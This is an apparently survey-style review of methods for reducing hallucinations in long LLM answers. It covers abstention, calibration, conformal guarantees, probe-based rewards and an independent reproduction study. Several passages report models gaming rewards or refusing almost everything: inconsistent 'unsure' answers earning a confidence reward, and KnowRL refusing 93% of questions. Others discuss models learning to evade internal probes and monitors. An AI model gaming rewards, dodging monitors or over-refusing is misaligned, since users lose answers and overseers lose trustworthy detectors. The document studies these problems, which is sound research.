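To make the training data, the researchers collected the model's own reasoning and had VeriScore check the claims in each step. A step counted as reliable if VeriScore found support for a large enough share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or weaken anything that came from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average VeriScore result from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

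A mark applies to a whole step, so it can be too broad. Suppose one step mentions Solvander's textbook, the prize and Toronto, and only the textbook has support. The step would probably count as unreliable, and the answer could leave out the textbook along with the two invented claims.

The model learned from 5,000 prompts to produce both the marks and the shorter answers. Smaller models then went through a second stage called distillation. The small model writes an answer, a larger model from the same family computes probabilities for each next token, and training moves the small model's probabilities towards the larger model's.

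The table gives F1 at K as a percentage, averaged over five sets of prompts and for biographies alone.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, biographies | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 48.2 |
| Refusing whole questions | 30.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 33.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 65.2 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 65.8 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 55.7 |
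| Marks and shorter answers | 69.1 | 49.7 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, then distillation | 70.6 | 49.6 | – | – |

Refusing whole questions lowered the scores drastically, because an empty answer gets an F1 of 0. The marks themselves seem to matter. Qwen3-14B's score on biographies rose from 43.5 to 48.1 when it imitated the shorter answers without marking its reasoning, and to 54.7 when it also used marks. The researchers also changed marks at random while the model was working. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter.

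The researchers say the method keeps answers informative, but the three Qwen3 models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. F1 at K can't fully show whether the answers stayed informative, because it gives no extra recall for supported claims beyond K.

A model can also abstain on units smaller than a claim. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) added a special rejection token to the model's vocabulary. If a training answer contains a date the model hasn't learned, the model can learn to assign probability to this token instead of the date. When it later writes an answer, a high probability on the token makes it less likely to choose uncertain words. They report fewer hallucinations in short and long answers with three models.

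### Saying something less specific

Deleting "she took her doctorate in 1938" also removes the fact that Solvander had a doctorate. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes selective abstraction, a method that keeps such information and needs no training. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every claim that scores below the threshold, it writes and scores a series of less specific versions. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.

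For Solvander's doctorate, the series might look like this:

| Version | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| She took her doctorate in 1938 | 0.40 |
| She took her doctorate around 1940 | 0.75 |
| She took her doctorate before 1950 | 0.90 |
| She had a doctorate | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the answer would say "around 1940". With a threshold of 0.85, it would say "before 1950".

A model could make nearly everything true by being extremely vague, so Goren and colleagues also measure how much information is left. For a claim about a person, the formula is

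I = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of people)

They count people in Wikidata, which lists about 12.4 million. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has an information value of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

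A higher threshold removes more errors but also more information. To compare methods across thresholds, the researchers plot the share of wrong claims against the information kept and measure the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Across five models, selective abstraction gave an area 21% smaller than deletion did on biographies and 13% smaller on LongFact. Asking the model to rewrite each doubtful claim worked almost as well, and selective abstraction was only 7% to 8% better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from softening claims one at a time, with a little more from the ordered series.

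The method depends on the model's stated confidence, so if the model is confident that Solvander won the prize, the claim stays as it is. A probe could supply the confidence scores instead, or prompt the model to retract a claim it has already written.

### Judging an answer by what readers predict from it

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge expressions of confidence by their effect on a reader. Suppose someone reads the biography and then has to say when Solvander took her doctorate. If the biography gives only 1938, the reader will be confident and wrong. If it gives 1941 a 60% chance and 1938 a 40% chance, the reader can make a forecast with the same probabilities. A model is linguistically calibrated if the probabilities in such forecasts match how often the answers are right. For example, answers that readers give a 60% chance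 should be right 60% of the time.

The training reward is

R = log f(y)

where f(y) is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. This reward favours honest confidence. Suppose the model's first choice between two dates is right 60% of the time. If it says 60%, its average reward is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 = −0.67. If it says 90%, the average falls to −0.98, because the confident errors cost so much.

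Band and colleagues turned each TriviaQA question into a request for a paragraph. Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, merged them into one whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim appeared. If 12 of 20 paragraphs gave the year as 1941, the merged paragraph might give that year a 60% chance. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the merged paragraphs, then trained it on the reward above, using small models in place of the reader.

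In tests on new trivia questions, people who read the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than those who read paragraphs from a version trained only for correct answers. The two groups' answers were about equally accurate. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test may exaggerate the effect on someone who knows the subject.

The model also expressed confidence fairly well in biographies, which it hadn't trained on. A larger share of its claims there were correct than those of the version trained for correct answers, which the researchers attribute partly to its claims being less precise. Another limit is that the model can waver between options that are all wrong. In one sample, it was unsure whether Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, came from Ireland or Scotland, but he is South African. The doubt is still a useful warning to readers.

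The reward also depends on only one stored question per paragraph. A paragraph about Solvander's doctorate could receive a high reward even if it included the invented post in Toronto.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

None of these methods guarantees how often an answer will be right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, offer one. For a chosen error rate α,

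P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

Their method finds a suitable confidence threshold in four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to n prompts and label every claim.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same prompt.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

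With 50 prompts and an error rate of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to the 41st threshold. A new answer's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places among the other 50. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%, and in those cases the chosen threshold removes every unsupported claim from the new answer.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

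- The new prompts and answers must come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so that any order of them would be equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- The program that turns the remaining claims back into prose must not add or remove any.
- "Supported" means whatever the people who made the labels took it to mean.

The 80% is also an average over prompts. Answers about famous people could be right 95% of the time and answers about people as obscure as Solvander only 50%. It also averages over possible sets of labelled prompts, so a particular set can give a threshold that does worse. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their own data in half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

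In tests on GPT-4, the method raised the share of biographies with no errors from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. It cut a short biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a political activist, to his dates, nationality, region and occupation. On real questions from Google users, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

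One repeated error can cause correct claims to be removed. If four of five other Solvander biographies also gave the wrong year, 1938, a safe threshold for her biography would have to remove every claim that appeared in four or fewer of them, which might include her birthplace and textbook. Goren and colleagues choose a threshold in a similar way, but limit the share of wrong claims instead of requiring every claim to be right.

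### Which labels a new model needs

| Method | Source of the correctness labels | What a new model needs |
|---|---|---|
| LoGU | FActScore procedure, run by GPT-4o | New labels for its own answers |
| CURE | VeriScore | New labels, and more during the final stage |
| Calibration-aware generation | VeriScore, applied to reasoning steps | New labels, though distillation needs none |
| Selective abstraction | None, unless the developer sets a target error rate | A new threshold if there is a target |
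| Linguistic calibration | Stored trivia answers | New merged paragraphs, but the same stored answers |
| Conformal factuality | Hand labels for 50 prompts per dataset | New hand labels |

Most of these methods still need separate labels for each model, but programs can generate most of those labels. Linguistic calibration comes closest to having reusable labels, because a stored answer such as "1941" can be used to score any model's paragraph.

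*LoGU* tests what happens when a developer reuses labels made for another model's answers. Training Llama 3 8B on data made from its own answers raised precision on biographies from 51.9% to 71.4%, and training it on data made from Mistral's answers raised it to 69.2%. The researchers conclude that the DPO stage should use a model's own answers, because these gave better results on all three test sets. But Mistral's data produced about nine-tenths of the gain on biographies, perhaps because the two models lack many of the same facts. Mistral's data worked less well in the first stage, where training Llama to imitate answers made from it lowered precision to 46.8%. Only the DPO stage reversed this loss.

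Reusing one model's labels for another is riskier when a developer wants a guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) chose thresholds using labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from an open model. The share of correct answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The method needs few labels, and checking 50 answers would cost $200 at the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid. However, Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowdworkers.

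### What doubt and missing detail cost the reader

Expressions of doubt help readers only if they are attached to the right claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a different task, where people worked with a model turn by turn and judged its statements. When the researchers added doubt to every incorrect statement and no others, people accepted 34% of the incorrect statements, compared with 59% without the added doubt. Their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

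The results were worse when the model's own uncertainty determined which statements were doubted, with 69% of the doubts falling on errors. People accepted 41% of the doubted errors, down from 57%, but their acceptance of correct statements that the model had wrongly doubted fell further, from 87% to 49%. They also accepted slightly more of the errors that carried no doubt, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because a statement without a warning seems safer when others have one. These changes were not statistically significant, so they are only a hint of what might happen with long answers.

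The amount of doubt matters too. Human raters for *LoGU* found answers most helpful when 20% of the statements in the training data expressed doubt. At 60%, helpfulness and fluency fell. Some raters said that a doubt about an important detail, such as a date of birth, was useful in itself. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long answer have to find each doubt, judge how serious it is and decide what to do about it, which takes more effort when there are more doubts.

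Less specific text avoids some of that work. Goren and colleagues found that people and language models generally preferred answers revised by selective abstraction to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model that wrote the answers. But a particular reader may still lose something important. Someone who only wants to know who Solvander was may not mind "around 1940", but someone looking for her thesis in a university archive needs the exact year.

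## Can a model's own internal signals replace an outside verifier?

Most of the methods so far rely on something outside the model, such as a person, a stored answer or a search engine, to decide which claims are right. But a model also produces signals about its own answers. It gives every token a probability, and its internal activity may differ between facts it learned in training and details it fabricates. In Henrike Solvander's biography, it might give "Gävle" a high probability but spread the probability for the year of her doctorate over several years. If these signals reliably separate learned facts from fabricated details, a developer can read them with almost no extra computation. They also come from the model being trained, so they avoid the problem of labels made for a different model.

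### Confidence in place of labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested this on short questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer of m tokens by the average log-probability of those tokens:

s = (log p₁ + … + log p_m) / m

If the two tokens of "Gävle" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, s is −0.16. If the two tokens of "1938" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, s is −1.06.

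They computed these scores once, before any training, and then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answer to the rest. For comparison, they trained a second version to say "I'm not sure" wherever the stored answer showed the model was wrong. They set the confidence threshold so that both versions answered a similar share of the 700 test questions.

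| Model | Wrong answers before training | After training on labels | After training on confidence | Questions answered after training on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

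The percentages of wrong answers exclude questions on which the model abstained. Asaria and colleagues could not detect a difference between the two kinds of training on any of the six models. This does not show that the methods are equally good, because the models answered so few questions. Qwen3-4B's 18.5%, for example, comes from only about 63 answers.

Abstaining this often also reduces the number of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B got about 32% of all questions right after training, compared with about 55% before, assuming it answered nearly every question then. A developer could choose a more lenient threshold, but a larger number of confident errors would then get through. Asaria and colleagues report that at one setting, 36% of all questions received wrong answers that the confidence score failed to flag. That setting must be much more lenient than the one in the table, where wrong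 answers make up only 2% to 7% of all questions. Without labels, the developer also has no direct way to tell which threshold gives an acceptable error rate.

#### Agreement as a reward

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) used agreement between answers as the signal, much as Tian and colleagues' consistency scorer did for biographies. The model answers a question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A small language model then groups answers with the same meaning. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is labeled "sure" and belongs to a group of at least five, or is labeled "unsure" and belongs to a smaller group. If six of ten answers date Solvander's doctorate to 1941 and the other four give different years, the six earn the reward if labeled "sure" and the four if labeled "unsure".

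An and Xu trained on one set of questions and tested on others. Their main measure combines how well a model answers questions it could answer before training with how well it abstains on the rest. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored 70.8 with their method and 49.5 with R-Tuning, which learns from correctness labels. On the kind of questions used in training, R-Tuning scored higher, at 79.0 compared with 74.3 for their method.

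Without a second reward for matching the stored answer, however, the confidence reward led the model to abstain on almost everything. The model could collect the reward every time by giving inconsistent wrong answers and labeling them all "unsure". Asaria and colleagues avoided this by measuring confidence before training began, so the model couldn't change the signal. An and Xu measured agreement during training and needed stored answers to keep the signal reliable.

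### Rewarding a model for what it could already say

A long answer has no single confidence score and no stored answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward a model for stating correct facts that the starting model already produces some of the time. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, prepare the reward in four steps:

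1. The starting model answers each prompt eight times.
2. A small model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, using ten documents from a stored copy of Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant details, become a checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim without looking anything up.

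During reinforcement learning, each answer earns three scores. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share it gets right among the checklist facts it either states correctly or contradicts. Truthfulness is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all the claims in the answer. In the preferred version, the factual reward is

R = ¼ recall + ¼ precision + ½ truthfulness

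Smaller terms encourage readable text and penalise excessive length.

Suppose Solvander's checklist contains six facts: her profession, home town, university, groundwater maps, textbook and the correct date of her doctorate. The correct date appeared in one of the eight samples. The example biography gets five facts right and contradicts the sixth, so its recall and precision are both 0.83. The prize and Toronto aren't on the checklist, so only the truthfulness model can penalise them. If that model gives 0.9 to each true claim and 0.3 to each false one, the whole biography scores 0.78, the version without the prize and Toronto scores 0.83, and the first sentence alone scores 0.74.

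Unlike the rubrics in Wang and colleagues' *From Refuse to Richness*, this checklist includes only facts that the starting model produced. That reduces the pressure to guess, but mentioning Solvander's dismissal earns no checklist credit if the starting model never mentioned it. Filler also remains a problem, since adding twenty true claims about aquifers, each scored 0.9, would raise the biography's reward from 0.78 to 0.84 before any length penalty.

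The table shows how each part of the reward affects Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of long-answer questions from the HalluLens benchmark. The win rate is the share of LongFact answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's.

| Reward | FActScore, biographies | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
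| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

The truthfulness score alone made the model cautious, and the checklist alone did little to improve accuracy. Together they raised precision without reducing recall. The very high win rates are less informative than they look because the starting model was a raw pretrained model with only ten example answers in its prompt.

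In a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues started from a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions and reason, then trained it with either their own reward or one based on FActScore and the number of claims. Their own reward gave a higher F1 on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610), but the two results were close on LongFact (0.692 and 0.685) and on Factory, a set of difficult prompts (0.242 and 0.247). The bigger advantage of their reward is speed. After 20 hours of preparation, computing it took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

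In Li and colleagues' method, the candidate claims come from the starting model, but Wikipedia determines in advance which ones enter the checklist and which ones the truthfulness model is trained to accept. The reward therefore depends on an outside verifier, although Li and colleagues describe it as coming entirely from the starting model's knowledge.

They also tested two rewards that did use only the model's own judgement. One rewarded the probability the model assigned to its claims being true. It raised precision on LongFact from 0.685 to 0.718, but recall fell from 0.614 to 0.232 and the judge preferred the new answers only 9% of the time. The other rewarded general confidence and left F1 on LongFact almost unchanged, at 0.502 compared with 0.507.

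### Reading doubt from internal activity

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both facts and wording. A model may split probability between "studied at" and "attended" even when it assigns a high probability to one university. A probe can target factual errors more specifically, because it learns from examples which patterns of internal activity tend to accompany false details.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes on names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude, equipped with web search, labelled these details in long answers. For each token, the simplest probe computes

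p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the token at one layer of the model, and w and b are learned weights. The result is an estimated probability that the token belongs to a false detail. The highest score among a detail's tokens becomes its score, because often only part of a phrase, such as the last digits of a year, is wrong.

On LongFact answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also trains a small set of weights added to the model, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. At a threshold where the stronger probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, it caught only about 70% of unsupported ones. In Solvander's biography, that would mean catching two of the three false claims and probably flagging none of the seven true ones.

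The labels limit how good the probes can be. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

A probe attached to one model also detected false details in other models' answers, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's answers. Developers can therefore save money by reusing labelled text. A probe for Mistral Small did nearly as well when trained on Llama's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own. But this result weakens the idea that a probe mainly measures its own model's knowledge. Much of what it detects may be general signs of invention, such as an oddly specific citation on an obscure topic.

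### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) went further and used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to reconsider doubtful claims in its own answers. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use "features" to mean concepts that a model represents in its internal activity.

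#### Training the probes

Gemma first wrote roughly 77,000 usable answers to prompts that Obeso and colleagues assembled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, extracted about five million claims from them and checked each one twice. It labelled 65% supported, 23% unsupported and the rest undecided.

For every unsupported claim, the researchers told Gemma that a "student" had written the text and that a grader suspected an error. Gemma had to choose one of three actions and write a short continuation:

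- **Maintain** the claim, which it did 39% of the time.
- **Retract** it, by saying which part it can't confirm (13%).
- **Correct** it, by giving the right information (48%).

Gemini then graded the retractions and corrections, and accepted 69% of the retractions but only 15% of the corrections. This gap makes sense because a model can withdraw a prize it invented for Solvander without any more information about her, but it can correct the date of her doctorate only if it can recall the right year, 1941.

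Four probes were trained on these labels. One finds claims in the text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and two grade interventions, one for retractions and the other for corrections. On held-out data, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94, and the two grading probes each had 0.88.

#### Training the model

In each training step, the model wrote 512 answers, and the probes picked out 1,024 claims that they rated at least 70% likely to be false. The model then wrote 32 possible interventions for each claim. The appropriate grading probe scored each intervention, and training made the higher-scoring ones for each claim more likely.

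The original Gemma also checked that each intervention was readable and specific. An unreadable one scored −0.2, and a vague one scored 0. Retractions could score at most 0.65 and corrections at most 0.95, because a model could otherwise default to retracting, the easier task. An adjustable penalty kept the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

About 17% of interventions on false claims succeeded before training, and about 52% did after 360 steps, according to Gemini. Successful corrections rose from about 4% to 17%, and successful retractions from 13% to 36%.

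#### What it cost

Prasad and colleagues estimate what Gemini's searches would have cost if it had graded every intervention for 300 steps:

32,768 interventions × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

With the probes, computing the rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 rented GPUs:

12.43 × 128 × $2.40 ≈ $3,818

That is about 90 times cheaper. Goodfire's website summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives an even lower cost of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps.

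These figures leave out the labels that trained the probes. Gemini checked the five million claims twice each in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests. It also graded about 660,000 interventions. At the same $0.035 per request, the labels would have cost about $58,000, about fifteen times as much as the rewards. Including them cuts the saving on a first run from a factor of 90 to between five and six. Later runs from the same starting model could reuse the probes, and the work by Obeso and colleagues suggests that some of the labels would also be useful for other models.

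#### What the 58% contains

The main result, that the trained model is 58% less likely to hallucinate, applies only when the probes keep running while the model writes. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 interventions, the grading probes help select one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. In one example, Gemma credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. The inserted text began "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven, although the model could not look anything up.

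The average counts per answer show where the reduction comes from.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, after counting claims that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | a further 13% |

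Only the first 10 points come from the changed model on its own. Training never directly rewarded the model for making fewer false claims in its first draft, so this improvement is a side effect of learning to correct them. The model didn't achieve it by writing less, since the number of claims per answer hardly changed (63.4 compared with 63.6).

The 35 points come from the effect of inserted text on what the model writes next. Goodfire suggests that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it, and that the corrections may also make the model more careful overall. The second seems more likely to explain most of the effect, since Zhao and colleagues found that errors planted in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies barely affected the rest. Much of this benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. When the original Gemma used the same detector and inserted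 its own, much worse interventions, it made about 26% fewer unsupported claims in the text as a whole, and the overall reduction was 31%.

The last 13 points are net of the true claims the model withdrew. Per answer, it properly corrected or retracted about 3.1 false claims and withdrew about 0.9 true ones.

#### What the detector misses

With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the detector flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of all the false claims (its recall). The model then failed to resolve 42% of the false claims the detector caught. Overall, the model successfully corrected or retracted about a third of the false claims in the final text, which would be one of the three in Solvander's biography.

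The trained model also relies too heavily on the detector. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept the claim roughly 30% to 40% of the time. The trained model almost never did, because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim. If the detector flagged Solvander's home town by mistake, the trained model would almost certainly withdraw or replace it.

A bad intervention can also spoil the rest of an answer. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model described it for a while, then wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case and kept retracting its statements. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

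### How much of the outside verifier remains?

The probes contain useful information that Gemma can't provide when prompted. In one test, the original Gemma wrote 256 interventions for each flagged claim, and the researchers selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Interventions selected with the probes succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those selected with Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's ratings as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training.

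But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so they reduce the need for an outside verifier but don't eliminate it. They can also reproduce Gemini's mistakes, such as rejecting true claims that are poorly documented online.

The test would not reveal this, because Gemini also judged the final answers, using the same prompts and search tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that they checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't give an error rate. Their published examples also show that a claim can be counted as fixed when the model has only replaced it with a more general one. In an answer about cardiac arrest, the model had invented a car crash on a particular highway as a cause of blood loss. It replaced the crash with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini counted the error as fixed.

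#### When a false belief looks like knowledge

Even perfect labels might not help with some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations with no basis in what the model has learned from those based on misleading associations. For example, if Solvander sat on the jury of the Nordic Geophysics Prize and many pages in the training data mention her name beside it, a model might "recall" that she won. The paper finds that a model produces such an error through much the same internal process it uses to recall a true fact, so its internal activity mainly shows whether it is recalling something, not whether the recalled claim is true.

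This would explain why the scores used by Asaria and colleagues didn't catch confident errors, and may account for some of the false claims that Goodfire's detector missed. Probes trained on outside labels do better than chance, so either the two kinds of recall sometimes look different or invented details make up most of the errors. Either way, an outside source is hardest to replace for errors caused by misleading associations. A list of the prize's winners would settle the question about Solvander, while sampling the model again would probably produce the same mistake.

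### Does training on an internal signal spoil it?

Many AI safety researchers object to using internal signals in training at all. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model could learn to stop making things up, or it could keep doing so but learn to represent its inventions differently, so that the probe no longer detects them. Some critics call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique", because researchers may need the same detectors to notice much more dangerous behaviour.

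Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the critics' case against the straightforward use of this approach in language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* supports research into other versions. He argues that the human brain does something similar, since just believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger its reward system. Neel Nanda, one of Obeso's co-authors, is unsure whether the technique would do more good than harm in the most advanced models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that it would be a mistake not to find out, and that the technique is too awkward to use in current training systems to pose an immediate risk.

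Goodfire replies that its method blocks the most direct way of fooling a probe. During training, the probes measure the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text, so the reward depends only on that text. If the new model changed how it represents the Nordic Geophysics Prize internally but wrote the same text, the reward would stay the same.

The probes also continued to work after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activity instead of the frozen copy's, the interventions the probes selected succeeded just as often. The detector caught about 61% of false claims in the trained model's ordinary answers and 56% with corrections inserted, compared with 62% for the original model. The drop to 56% may mean only that the remaining errors were harder to detect, but it could also mean that the detector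 was starting to fail.

Even with the frozen copy, the model can find text that the probe wrongly scores highly. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model's internal representations to change. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that some simpler probes became easy to evade as a model's answers grew longer during training. Goodfire's probes are more elaborate, and Gemini's verdicts improved along with the reward, so nothing suggests that the model found a serious loophole in 360 steps. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so exploiting errors that Gemini misses would look like progress. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the result.

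## Do the reported gains hold up outside the papers that report them?

The researchers who proposed these methods mostly tested them themselves, and they usually also chose the base model, the prompts, the verifier and the score. For Goodfire's probes, Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results. Amatya and colleagues independently checked five methods. They first repeated each one in its original set-up, as closely as they could, and then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model and scored the results in the same way.

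Two of the five, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers collected beforehand. The other three, FAITH, KnowRL and Meta's reward for precision and relevance, use reinforcement learning. FAITH adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model can answer it correctly. KnowRL rewards a reasoning model for answering short questions correctly, and gives partial credit for accurate facts in its reasoning when the answer is wrong.

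### Repeating the original experiments

None of the five reproduced completely.

| Result | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: lead over standard training in biography precision | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate on general prompts | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1 at 100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: accuracy on SimpleQA, ignoring refusals | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
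| Meta's reward: precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH: average gain in precision from reinforcement learning | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

When Amatya and colleagues repeated FLAME, its gain in accuracy was about half the published size, and its helpfulness did not hold up. They retrained Llama 2 70B in full, which took 547 GPU hours. They used substitutes for the code and reward models, which FLAME's developers had not released, and for the version of GPT-4 that judged the original answers, which is no longer available. These substitutes may explain part of the lower win rate.

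The retrained FactAlign model got worse, but this run left out the data on general helpfulness, and *FactAlign* had already reported that the method fails without that data. The Llama 3 8B model that FactAlign's developers released did improve on its starting model, though modestly. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, and its F1 at 100 was 2.7 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2.

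KnowRL's score reproduced, but it is misleading because it leaves out the questions the model refused to answer. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model refused 10% and got nine right, which is 2.0% of the 449 it answered. The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got only two right, which is 5.7% of the 35 it answered.

KnowRL's reward makes frequent refusals likely. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so an attempt with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. That is more than a refusal earns only if p exceeds two-thirds, and few models are that reliable on SimpleQA. The model ended up refusing nearly every question in training runs that used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, and in runs that skipped the initial imitation stage. In a run that followed the paper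 on both points, refusals stayed near 0.2% during training.

With Meta's reward, Amatya and colleagues could run only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. They also trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. Precision rose slightly, by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions, but the number of supported claims fell, whereas it had risen in Meta's experiment. Before the evaluation, Amatya and colleagues predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one.

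Amatya and colleagues ran FAITH without its final retrieval stage because the training data for that stage arrived too late. The complete system gained about 10 points in the original paper, so most of FAITH's published benefit remains untested. The version they tested did not learn to abstain. It refused almost none of the questions that FAITH's own estimator classed as unknown, which made up between 17% and 56% of each dataset.

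### One model and one set of tests

For the direct comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method, again using adapters. They used VeriScore to check the models' answers to 490 biography prompts and 248 fact-seeking instructions. They also calculated a second set of scores that gives no credit for supported claims a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt.

The table covers the biographies. Precision is the average over answers, so it differs from the ratio of the two claim counts.

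| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1 at 20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Meta's reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
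| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

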